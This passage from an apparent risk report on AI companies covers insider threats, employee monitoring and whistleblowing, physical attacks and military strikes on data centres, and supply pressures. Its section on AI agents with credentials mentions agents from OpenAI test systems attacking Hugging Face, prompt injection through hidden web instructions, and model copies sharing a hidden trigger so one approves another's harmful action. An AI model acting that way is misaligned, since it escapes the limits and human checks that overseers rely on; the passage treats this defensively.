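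Impostors can get inside a company without help from existing staff. According to Manraj, North Korean hackers have posed as IT workers to get jobs at AI companies. In one case he describes, a new employee used deepfake technology to get hired, disguised his internet connection to hide his location, and began installing malicious software as soon as he had access to the network. In another, an impostor stole company data and demanded a six-figure ransom. Manraj does not name either employer, so the cases illustrate how the fraud works but provide little evidence of how often it succeeds against AI companies.

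An impostor may also do the job quietly for months to collect a salary, which makes him harder to catch. A manager pleased with his work may give him more access.

### How common insider misconduct is

There appears to be no public count of insider incidents at AI companies. Most known cases became public because a company sued, prosecutors brought charges or users noticed something strange. Employees who were quietly dismissed and thieves who were never caught don't appear in the public record.

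Figures from neighbouring industries are only a rough guide. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on AI infrastructure by the American Security Project, a think tank, cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as frequent as those by outsiders. This does not mean that an AI company faces five malicious employees for every hacker, because such surveys can include careless staff and count only the breaches that companies notice and admit to. Insiders who disguise the damage as an error are also less likely to be counted than clumsy ones.

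The same report cites a January 2026 assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees power grid reliability. The assessment rated the insider threat to the grid at 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact, the highest in the assessment. These scores are expert judgements about power companies, not measured frequencies. The American Security Project notes that no equivalent rating exists for AI data centres, and that their operators have no general duty to report intrusions.

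Even a low rate of insider misuse could matter to a large company. Suppose one employee in 1,000 seriously misuses access each year, a figure invented for illustration. If 5,000 employees can copy a model's weights, the company can expect about five cases a year and is almost certain to have at least one. If only 50 can, the chance of at least one case in a year falls to about 5 per cent.

### Controls, from access to departure

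Companies can therefore start with least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires and removing it when a task ends. The ByteDance intern worked on advertising technology but interfered with another team's AI work, according to heise online. If so, separate permissions for each team might have stopped him. Access limits do less against someone like Ding, whose job gave him a legitimate reason to read many of the documents he took.

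For the most dangerous actions, such as changing the system prompt or exporting the weights, a company can require one engineer to make the request and a second to check it. Software should block the action until it has both approvals, because a written rule alone is too easy to ignore. No single administrator should be able to switch the check off. Companies still need an emergency procedure for overnight outages, with a review the next day. The second person must also read the change properly, because approving colleagues' work out of habit adds delay without protecting the company.

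The third control is a log of who read, copied or changed each file, which must be kept on a separate system that the people it covers cannot edit. Software can then use the log to model each person's normal activity and warn the security team about anything unusual, such as a very large download. Manraj recommends this approach, but a patient thief may defeat it. If Ding took 1,000 files over 346 days, he averaged about three a day, which many engineers might read in ordinary work. A warning that files were going to a personal cloud account would have been more useful than one about the volume. Comparing badge records with the locations of his logins might also have exposed the trick with the intern.

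Vetting candidates by meeting them in person and checking their documents and past employers can catch an impostor, but it cannot predict what an honest recruit will do years later. Google hired Ding almost three years before the first known upload. Rejecting people because of their nationality would turn away many talented researchers and do nothing about grievances or greed. Repeated checks on the few people with the most sensitive access seem more useful. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to American AI data centres, according to the American Security Project, and a cleaner or a supplier's technician may be able to reach the machines.

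Companies also need to act before an employee leaves. If xAI's account is right, cutting off Li's access on his last day would have been too late, because he took the files in July after accepting the new job. Moving a departing engineer off sensitive work as soon as he resigns helps only if he has not already copied what he wants.

RAND's security levels combine many of these measures, but a company can introduce the basic ones without aiming for a particular level.

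### Surveillance and whistleblowing

Monitoring employees also has drawbacks. At the invented company described earlier, five of the 5,000 employees misuse their access. Suppose its monitoring software flags four of the five, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Misusing access | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 4,945 | 4,946 |

Only about one in 13 of the flagged employees has done anything wrong, so the company should treat a warning as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. Interrogating or suspending all 54 could create the kind of grievances that lead to sabotage.

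Critics of workplace surveillance also worry that it discourages dissent. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may want to compare notes with a colleague, consult a lawyer or write to a regulator. If the company reads every message, she may keep quiet, and the company loses a warning it needed. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him after he raised safety concerns about Grok, according to Konduparty (2026). The allegation is unproven, but such stories may still discourage other employees from speaking up.

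Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. It can involve confidential documents, so investigators cannot distinguish it from theft using access logs alone. How much the person took, whom they gave it to and what they hoped to achieve matter more. Sending a regulator one suppressed test result is very different from taking a thousand technical files to a start-up. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act partly reflects this difference by protecting people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It offers less protection to a researcher who fears a danger that breaks no law.

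Reasonable people will disagree about whether the public benefit justifies the breach when an employee gives journalists thousands of pages to prove one serious danger. Sabotage in protest is easier to judge, because it can hurt customers who had no part in the dispute and gives nobody the information needed to check whether the protester was right. An employee who openly refuses to work on a project neither leaks information nor sabotages anything, and should not count as an insider threat.

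A company can monitor its model weights closely without reading everyone's conversations. It can also give staff a reporting channel for concerns that is hidden from their managers and the security team. If investigators need to read someone's messages, a person outside the dispute should have to approve it, and the company should log the investigators' searches. These rules would slow some investigations, but they would make it harder for a manager to use the security team against a critic.

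### AI agents with credentials

AI companies increasingly give their own AI agents logins to write code, run experiments and repair systems. The usual definition of an insider covers only people, but an agent can do many of the same things much faster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were outsiders to that company, but they had started inside OpenAI's test systems.

Treating an AI agent as an insider makes sense when deciding what it may access. Narrow permissions, human approval and logs it cannot edit limit the damage if the agent misunderstands its task or follows an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page. The comparison is less useful for vetting, since an agent has no employment history to check. The people who gave the agent access remain responsible for its actions.

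Two-person approval may also offer less protection when copies of the same AI model fill both roles. Two human colleagues are unlikely to share the same grievance or accept the same bribe, but two copies of a model may share the same flaw. A hidden trigger or misleading document that leads one copy to take a harmful action may well lead the other to approve it. A person, or at least a differently trained model, should therefore check an agent's most dangerous actions.

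## Physical sabotage and violence by individuals and groups

People can also harm an AI company without a login or any technical skill, for example by setting fire to a power cable or threatening staff. Some attackers act alone, while others belong to political groups or take money from a foreign state. Military attacks, such as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026, count as geopolitical hazards instead.

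### The equipment outside the building

A data centre's chips sit behind walls, guards and locked doors, but much of the equipment they depend on has to be outdoors or away from the site. Transformers, which lower the voltage of grid electricity, usually stand in a fenced yard called a substation. Fibre-optic cables run for many kilometres under roads and fields. Cooling units release heat into the open air, so operators often put them on the roof or beside the building.

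| Equipment | Likely effect of losing it | What may keep the service running | Rough time to repair or replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Part or all of the site loses grid power | A second power supply, batteries, generators | Days for a minor repair, often a year or more for a large new unit |
| Fibre route on land | Users lose their connection, or it slows down | Cables that follow a different route | Hours to days |
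| Outdoor cooling unit | Operators have to slow down or switch off some chips | Spare cooling units | Days for a repair, weeks or months for a large new unit |

Large transformers take so long to replace because manufacturers build them to order. Power may return much sooner, since engineers can reroute it or install temporary equipment. Generators can also help, but they burn roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt site would need about 600,000 litres a day, so generators are better suited to an outage of hours than one of weeks.

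According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), a company with spare chips elsewhere can move its customers to another site, though few companies have had much chance to practise this. Some operators are building their own substations to gain more control over their power supply. This lets them choose the fences and guards, but they still depend on power lines that cross other people's land.

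### Attacks on power supplies

Prosecutors say that on 21 June 2026 a 23-year-old man entered a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that powers a nearby data centre. They say he caused an explosion and fire while trying to attach a homemade bomb to a breaker, a switch that cuts off a faulty circuit. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports that he was badly burned and called the emergency services himself. The damage came to $148,000, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* (2026), and his trial is due to begin in March 2027. His motive is unclear. He may have objected to data centres or had a grievance against the power company.

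An arson attack in Berlin did much more damage. On 3 January 2026 attackers set fire to a bridge carrying power cables in the south-west of the city. They destroyed or damaged five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables, according to heise online's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage*. About 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses lost power, and engineers did not complete a temporary repair until 7 January. Frymark writes in *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* that it was the city's longest power cut since 1945. The attack also caused widespread internet outages (DW, 2026).

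The far-left group Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility for the arson attack on Berlin's grid in a statement that the authorities consider authentic. The group objected to fossil fuels and linked the attack to energy-intensive AI data centres, according to Transformers Magazine's *Militants claim arson attack on Berlin grid*. However, local residents suffered most, including those in 74 care homes. Federal prosecutors have opened a terrorism investigation.

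The fifteen cables failed together because they shared a route. A data centre operator that pays for two power supplies therefore needs to know whether their cables run side by side anywhere. The same applies to fibre, since two internet carriers may rent space in the same underground duct.

A crowd can also attack a data centre, and guards who could stop one intruder may have little chance against it. During protests in Nepal in 2025, demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025), an American security research organisation. The data centre was not an AI site, and the protests were partly about corruption and unemployment.

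### Why cable damage is hard to attribute

Most cable damage comes without a statement like Vulkangruppe's, and a deliberate cut can look like an accident. On land, builders often dig through fibre by mistake, and thieves sometimes cut it while looking for copper. The thieves do not intend to disconnect anyone, so even proof that a cut was deliberate does not establish sabotage.

Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of the damage to undersea cables. Investigators can use tracking data to identify which ship crossed a cable when it failed, and compare marks on the seabed with the ship's anchor. This may show what broke the cable, but not whether the crew meant to break it. A captain can say that the anchor slipped in bad weather or that nobody noticed it dragging. To prove intent, investigators usually need other evidence, such as messages, payments or a crew member's testimony.

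Accidental cable faults are so common that a single odd movement by a ship is weak evidence of sabotage. In a hypothetical year with 200 cable faults, four might be sabotage, with the ship slowing down oddly in all four cases and in 5 per cent of the accidents. Investigators would then find about 14 ships that had slowed down oddly, of which about ten had damaged cables by accident.

Courts may also lack the jurisdiction to decide whether damage was deliberate. In December 2024 the oil tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland, damaging a power cable and several telecommunications cables. Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who denied wrongdoing. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters.

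An AI company can reroute its traffic before it knows what damaged a cable. The cause matters more when deciding how to protect the cable afterwards. Burying it more deeply or marking it better on charts can prevent accidents, but a saboteur could use the same charts to find it.

### Attacks and threats against people

Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of Indianapolis's City-County Council, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were home but unhurt, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a zoning change for a $500 million data centre in his district, which he had publicly supported. He said after the shooting that he still supported it, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson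 stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Police had made no arrest by September, according to Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

Four days after the shooting, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate, and security staff put out the flames, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Less than an hour later, the man allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about five kilometres away, and threatened to burn down the building. He had a jug of kerosene when police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt.

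The authorities say the man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said he had not wanted to harm anyone, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The judge granted the lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation.

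Threats are much more common than attacks and can be disruptive even when nobody carries them out. On 22 April workers fled an Amazon construction site in Manassas, Virginia, after a handwritten note claimed that more than ten homemade bombs would explode within half an hour. Police with sniffer dogs found nothing, according to World Journal's *抗議數據中心升溫 全國爆數十起暴力恐嚇*. In November managers partly evacuated a data centre in Georgia after someone found a written shooting threat. Police searched the building and declared it safe, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center*.

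An attack on an executive could kill someone but would not shut down any servers. Threats against technicians are more likely to affect the service if frightened staff stay at home. Threats against local officials can affect future capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May over threats about a planned campus for OpenAI and the software company Oracle. In Marshall, also in Michigan, council members received a death threat ten days after the town banned new data centres for a year. It is unclear whether the sender supported or opposed data centres.

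### Motives and lawful opposition

Attackers have different ideologies. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* lists fears about jobs, energy and water use, and mass surveillance among the reasons for opposing AI. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written about the "impending extinction" of humanity, while the note at Gibson's house was about data centres. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have combined opposition to data centres with antisemitic messages, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). A security plan aimed at one political movement would therefore miss many potential attackers.

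Others act on false rumours. Officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, received violent messages from across the country, although the township had no data centre project and had temporarily banned such projects. Scripps News also describes a builder in California who was building houses but received abusive calls at night from people who thought he was building a data centre.

A foreign state can also pay local people to attack a target, which lets it deny involvement. In October 2025 a British court jailed a man for 17 years for organising an arson attack on a Ukraine-linked warehouse in London on behalf of Russia's Wagner Group. A paid arsonist may know or care little about the target, so the usual warning signs, such as angry posts about AI, could be missing. No link between a foreign state and the attacks in Indianapolis, San Francisco or Mesa has been publicly established.

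Most opponents of AI and data centres use lawful means such as protests, court cases and elections, which have delayed the industry much more than sabotage has. Opponents blocked projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and about 100 proposals to pause construction were under consideration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead* (2026). Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said that foreign countries were spreading misinformation to slow construction. Even if he is right, residents who oppose data centres because they worry about their electricity bills are engaging in politics rather than sabotage.

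After the attack on Altman's home, some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring violence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported. Someone who calls for the murder of executives bears some responsibility if a follower attempts it. But warning that AI could be dangerous is not a call for violence, and many AI researchers and company leaders give the same warning. In a CNN poll in September, almost nine in ten Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing number of data centres. That concern is too common to help the police identify the few people who might attack a data centre.

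Restricting lawful opposition could also make violence more likely. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines how new terrorist causes emerge. According to Exame's account of the study, people are more likely to turn to violence if they believe that peaceful methods cannot work. Threats may encourage this belief by making officials less accessible. After threats against its leaders, Emporia, Kansas, moved two commission meetings online and dropped public comment, which left peaceful residents with fewer ways to object.

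### Whether the danger is rising

In September 2025, *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, by the risk consultancy RANE, reported only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. The attacks of 2026 look like a clear increase, but the numbers are very small. McCabe counts two terrorist attacks in the United States, in Indianapolis and San Francisco, and found no link between them and no coordinated campaign.

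If such attacks had always averaged one a year, chance alone would produce two or more in about one year in four. Amy Cooter, an extremism researcher, raised a similar problem with an earlier study of left-wing attacks that McCabe co-wrote. The study relied on five cases, which she called "a really low case number", according to LAist.

The count also depends on the definition. McCabe counts only violence by non-state attackers who intend to kill and to intimidate a wider audience for a political purpose. An attack on an unstaffed substation would not normally qualify, although it is more likely than a shooting at a councillor's home to stop an AI service. A broader count could include the destruction of more than 240 AI-equipped number-plate cameras in the United States by early September. But those attacks are part of a dispute about police surveillance and provide little evidence about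 the risk to data centres.

The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, but it does not identify any specific case, which makes the claim hard to check.

There is better evidence that threats have increased. The Soufan Center collected posts from X and Reddit for a year and found that threatening ones rose sharply in April 2026 and were still elevated in July, according to Tom's Hardware. Most threatened infrastructure rather than people. Some of the increase may reflect publicity after the two April attacks, and posting a threat takes far less commitment than carrying it out.

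CNN examined more than 100 police reports from a single year, about 70 of which concerned alleged threats, intimidation or planned assaults. The rest included protests and requests for extra patrols, according to ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. There were more than ten bomb threats, at least nine of them in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a very high concentration of data centres. Very few of the threats led to violence. These figures show that threats are common, but without a comparable count for an earlier year they don't show how quickly threats are increasing.

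Companies are also building more data centres, so attacks could become more frequent even if the risk to each site stayed the same. McCabe would be more worried if attackers began to copy one another's methods, or if extremist groups openly supported the violence.

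## War and state pressure

In 2026 armed forces began bombing commercial data centres, first in the Persian Gulf and later in Ukraine and Russia. The fences and guards that may stop an arsonist cannot stop a drone. Governments can also harm an AI company more slowly, by cutting off its chips, fuel or raw materials.

### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The UN's disarmament research institute considers this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such data centres (UNIDIR, *Clouds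 of war*, 2026).

A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, but accounts differ on whether Iran targeted it. RUSI blames debris from a nearby strike. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, says that a drone reportedly hit nearby and may have narrowly missed the data centre or been meant for something else. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran's Fars News Agency called the attack deliberate. That claim does not settle the matter, because Iran had an obvious reason to present an accidental hit as planned.

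More strikes followed on both sides. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026). Another Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, and the next day Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July. According to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), Iran said Amazon was providing cloud services for US military intelligence.

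Mint (2026) reports that the drone strikes damaged equipment, disrupted the electricity supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. A power failure stops undamaged servers elsewhere in the building, and water can ruin machines that the explosion and fire did not reach. Engineers must dry and test wet equipment before they can safely restore power.

### Why the spare zones did not help

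The strikes put two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region out of action, though the zones are meant to back one another up. The strikes also impaired one zone in the Bahrain region, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026).

A service that divides its work equally between three zones needs 50 per cent more capacity than it uses on a normal day to survive the loss of one zone, because the other two must each handle half the work instead of a third. To survive the loss of two, it needs three times its normal capacity, because the last zone must handle everything. Many databases also accept a change only when a majority of their copies agree, so a database with one copy in each zone would stop accepting changes if two zones failed. A customer could therefore have followed the usual advice to spread its service across zones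 and still have lost it.

Several large banks in the UAE reported outages, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app, went down. AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other parts of the world. Some banks, government agencies and healthcare providers could not, because local rules required them to keep their data in the country. Services in the UAE were still disrupted on 11 March, according to Just Security.

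In September, AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites damaged in the strikes, Mint reports. Most customers had been able to resume work in other regions using backups or data that had remained accessible. For the rest, the loss of access became a permanent loss of data.

AI companies can move some of their work more easily than banks can. A user who waits several seconds for an answer will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second for the round trip to Europe. But the company needs spare AI chips in Europe, which it may not have when demand is high. A large training run is harder to move partway through because it needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place.

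### Why Iran chose data centres

RUSI suggests three overlapping reasons for the strikes. Hitting American technology companies imposes economic costs and discourages investment in the Gulf, it might disrupt military computing, and it makes ordinary people feel the war when their banking and delivery apps fail. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using these sites.

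A simpler explanation is that the data centres were easy to hit. Georgia Tech notes that Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE and Bahrain, and that only a small share of those that reached civilian targets, including airports and hotels, hit data centres. Data centres are large and fragile, and usually have no air defences of their own. On this view, the risk to them depends mainly on whether they are within range of a war, and an AI company could do little to reduce it except build elsewhere.

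Iran's Revolutionary Guards have published a list of 29 target sites in the region, including some owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Goldman. Stargate UAE, a campus planned for Abu Dhabi with OpenAI among its partners, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Its owners could lose far more in one strike than Amazon did in March. They may also struggle to insure it, since premiums are rising steeply and some insurers will not cover certain risks.

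### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia had long bombed Ukraine's power grid, but in September 2026 it began a campaign against data centres. On 23 September it damaged one in Kyiv that held network equipment for the internet provider UTELS, disrupting internet access for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). The hosting company MiroHost also lost its Kyiv data centre that day, but only about one in 20 of its customers had problems because it had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

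Two days later Russia hit a building that housed a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. But on 26 September another company, Cosmonova, had to shut its damaged data centre, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The Russian Defence Ministry said it was attacking data centres because they processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. The next day it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox".

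The Ukrainian companies lost equipment, but the country stayed online. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia would have to strike about a hundred sites continuously to be effective. Ukraine has many small data centres and internet providers, while Russia's are more concentrated. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimated that about 80 per cent of Russian data centres are in or around Moscow.

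### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with taxis, payments, maps, cloud services and an AI assistant called Alisa. On 8 October Ukrainian drones hit its data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region. They hit a second in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on 11 October, according to the Associated Press's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Ukraine struck a data centre in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October, and one near St Petersburg serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

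Yandex had rehearsed for an accident that disabled one of its six data centres. If all six did equal work, the other five would each have had to do 20 per cent more. Yandex instead lost three centres within four days, which would have doubled the work of the remaining three. The increase may have been larger, since the Associated Press describes the lost centres as key sites.

Payments, taxi bookings, deliveries and access to personal data failed, and some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Alisa and other AI chatbots also suffered lasting disruption. Yandex used its other data centres to restore most important cloud services within days, and by late October it said that the main functions of all its services were working. But Инк reported that Yandex withdrew its annual forecast, which had included revenue growth of about 20 per cent, because it could not yet reliably estimate the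 effects.

About 3 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Yandex blamed severe equipment damage and customers who had not kept external backups. It said customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing. Yandex has an interest in partly blaming its customers, but many of them probably did assume that a large cloud company would not lose three buildings in a week.

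The harm from the other two attacks was less obvious. Sberbank's data centre was still under construction, and the bank said its services were operating normally. VKontakte's owner also said its services were working, although users reported problems, according to The Kyiv Independent.

### The dispute over Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers, which were in its data centres at Sasovo and Vladimir. Satellite images showed serious damage to the company's sites. Mikhail Klimarev, head of a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that he doubted anything had survived intact, partly because soot harms electronics.

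On 26 October Yandex said all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company knows far more than anyone working from satellite images, but it needs to reassure investors and customers. Earlier that month Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, had said nobody really knew how bad the damage was, according to the Armenian site Mitk (2026).

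Even if Yandex is right, its AI work lost time, because the machines were still offline when it made its announcement and engineers must reconnect and test them before training can resume. The delay could be much longer if Yandex is wrong, since Western sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy the Nvidia A100 chips that the supercomputers use. Klimarev doubted whether repairs would be possible within a year, or at all. He and Bendett expect the strikes to set back Russian AI considerably, but Russia was already years behind the United States and China, so the effect of the drones is hard to separate from that of Russia's other difficulties.

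### How many attacks there have been

The table counts the attacks named in these press accounts and military statements, with repeated attacks on the same site counted separately. For some entries, the only source is the side that claimed the attack.

| Country hit | Reported by the owner or the press | Known only from the attacker's claim |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2 (Amazon) | 1 (Oracle) |
| Bahrain | 3 (Amazon) | 0 |
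| Iran | 1 (Bank Sepah) | 0 |
| Ukraine | 3 (Kyiv, 23 to 26 September) | 8 |
| Russia | 5 (Yandex, Sberbank, VKontakte) | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 9 |

The eight Russian claims come from a list by the Russian technology news outlet CNews (2026) of sites that the Defence Ministry said it had hit, most recently in Dnipro on 2 December. Some of these claims may involve the same buildings as the attacks in the middle column. The table may also omit attacks on Iran, since UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which relays a Bloomberg report, refers to several data centres in Tehran.

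All of these attacks took place in countries that were already under fire. They provide little evidence about the danger to a data centre in Iowa or Sweden, except that an enemy at war with the United States or Sweden might now consider such a data centre an ordinary target.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a data centre becomes a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but according to Just Security, the same test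 binds them as customary law.

Storing military intelligence or running AI for military planning would meet the first part. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough, because the particular building must be serving the armed forces or going to serve them. Past use does not count either. If a company trained a military model in a data centre and then moved it elsewhere, the earlier training would not justify bombing the empty site.

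Before it strikes, the attacker must also have enough information to judge that a data centre is a military target, and the prevailing view is that it must treat the site as civilian if there is doubt. Iranian media said the strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting enemy operations, but Iran had to establish that role before striking. US rules generally require military data to stay in the United States or on American bases, and there is no public evidence that any armed force used the sites Iran hit. If no armed force was using them or going to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

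Many data centres hold both military and civilian data, and lawyers disagree about which civilian harm counts when one is attacked. Once part of a building is in military use, the whole building generally becomes a military objective, but the attacker must still not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible building towards that harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, so under its view an attacker would have to consider damage to servers that run a hospital's records, even if other servers in the building plan air strikes. Lawyers also disagree about whether the loss of the data itself counts.

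These rules make military customers a physical risk for AI companies. According to Kahn, the American armed forces have reportedly used Claude, running on AWS, for intelligence assessments and identifying targets in Iran. A data centre used for this work could be a lawful target even if most of its users were students and programmers. The Intercept (2026) quotes the international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos as saying that a data centre used "solely or primarily" for military purposes can be attacked. Keeping military work in separate buildings would therefore make the others harder to attack lawfully, but this would protect them only if the enemy knew about the separation and cared about it.

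Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks the strikes on Russian data centres probably broke humanitarian law, according to Mitk. Russia and Ukraine can each argue that the other's data centres serve its war effort, but general statements about intelligence or satellite images cannot show that a particular building was a lawful target.

### Chips, materials, energy and cables

A government can put pressure on AI companies without a war. In August 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, to China and Russia, and it has since widened and revised these controls several times. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter, mostly for chips it could no longer sell there. Chinese developers lost access to the hardware, and if that delays a new model, the delay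 can cost them more than the chips would have.

Companies can also come under pressure from their own governments. After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Trump administration classified the company as a "supply chain risk", although the defence secretary planned to keep using Claude in military systems for up to six months, according to Just Security. Anthropic's servers kept running, but a company with such a label can lose government contracts, and its other customers may become nervous.

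AI companies probably depend most on Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share has probably fallen, but not by enough that other factories could quickly replace Taiwan's. The study estimated that replacing them permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion.

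If Taiwan were blockaded or invaded, AI companies could keep running existing services for years on the chips they already have, gradually losing capacity as hardware wore out. But they could not expand or train much larger models, and prices would rise as everyone competed for the remaining chips. A company with many chips in operation might even gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

Shortages of materials can have similar effects. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between servers. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. World production is only a few hundred tonnes a year, so companies can stockpile gallium more easily than fuel. However, a factory that runs out cannot simply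 switch to another metal.

Energy supplies are much harder to store. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that oil equal to about a fifth of world consumption passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2024, along with about a fifth of the trade in liquefied natural gas. Iran closed the strait during the war. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and makes much of its electricity from gas, so a long closure could affect chip factories thousands of kilometres from the fighting. For data centres elsewhere, the main effect would be higher prices for electricity and for diesel for their backup generators.

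Undersea cables pass through the same region. Seventeen run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, according to Kahn. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, said that closing the Red Sea and Hormuz routes at once would be "a globally disruptive event". An AI company might suffer less than many others, because a written answer is a few kilobytes, far smaller than a video, and can still get through a crowded connection. But users in countries with few other cables could lose the service entirely, and repair ships may be unable to work in a war zone.

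### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

States might one day attack an AI company because of the model it is building, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

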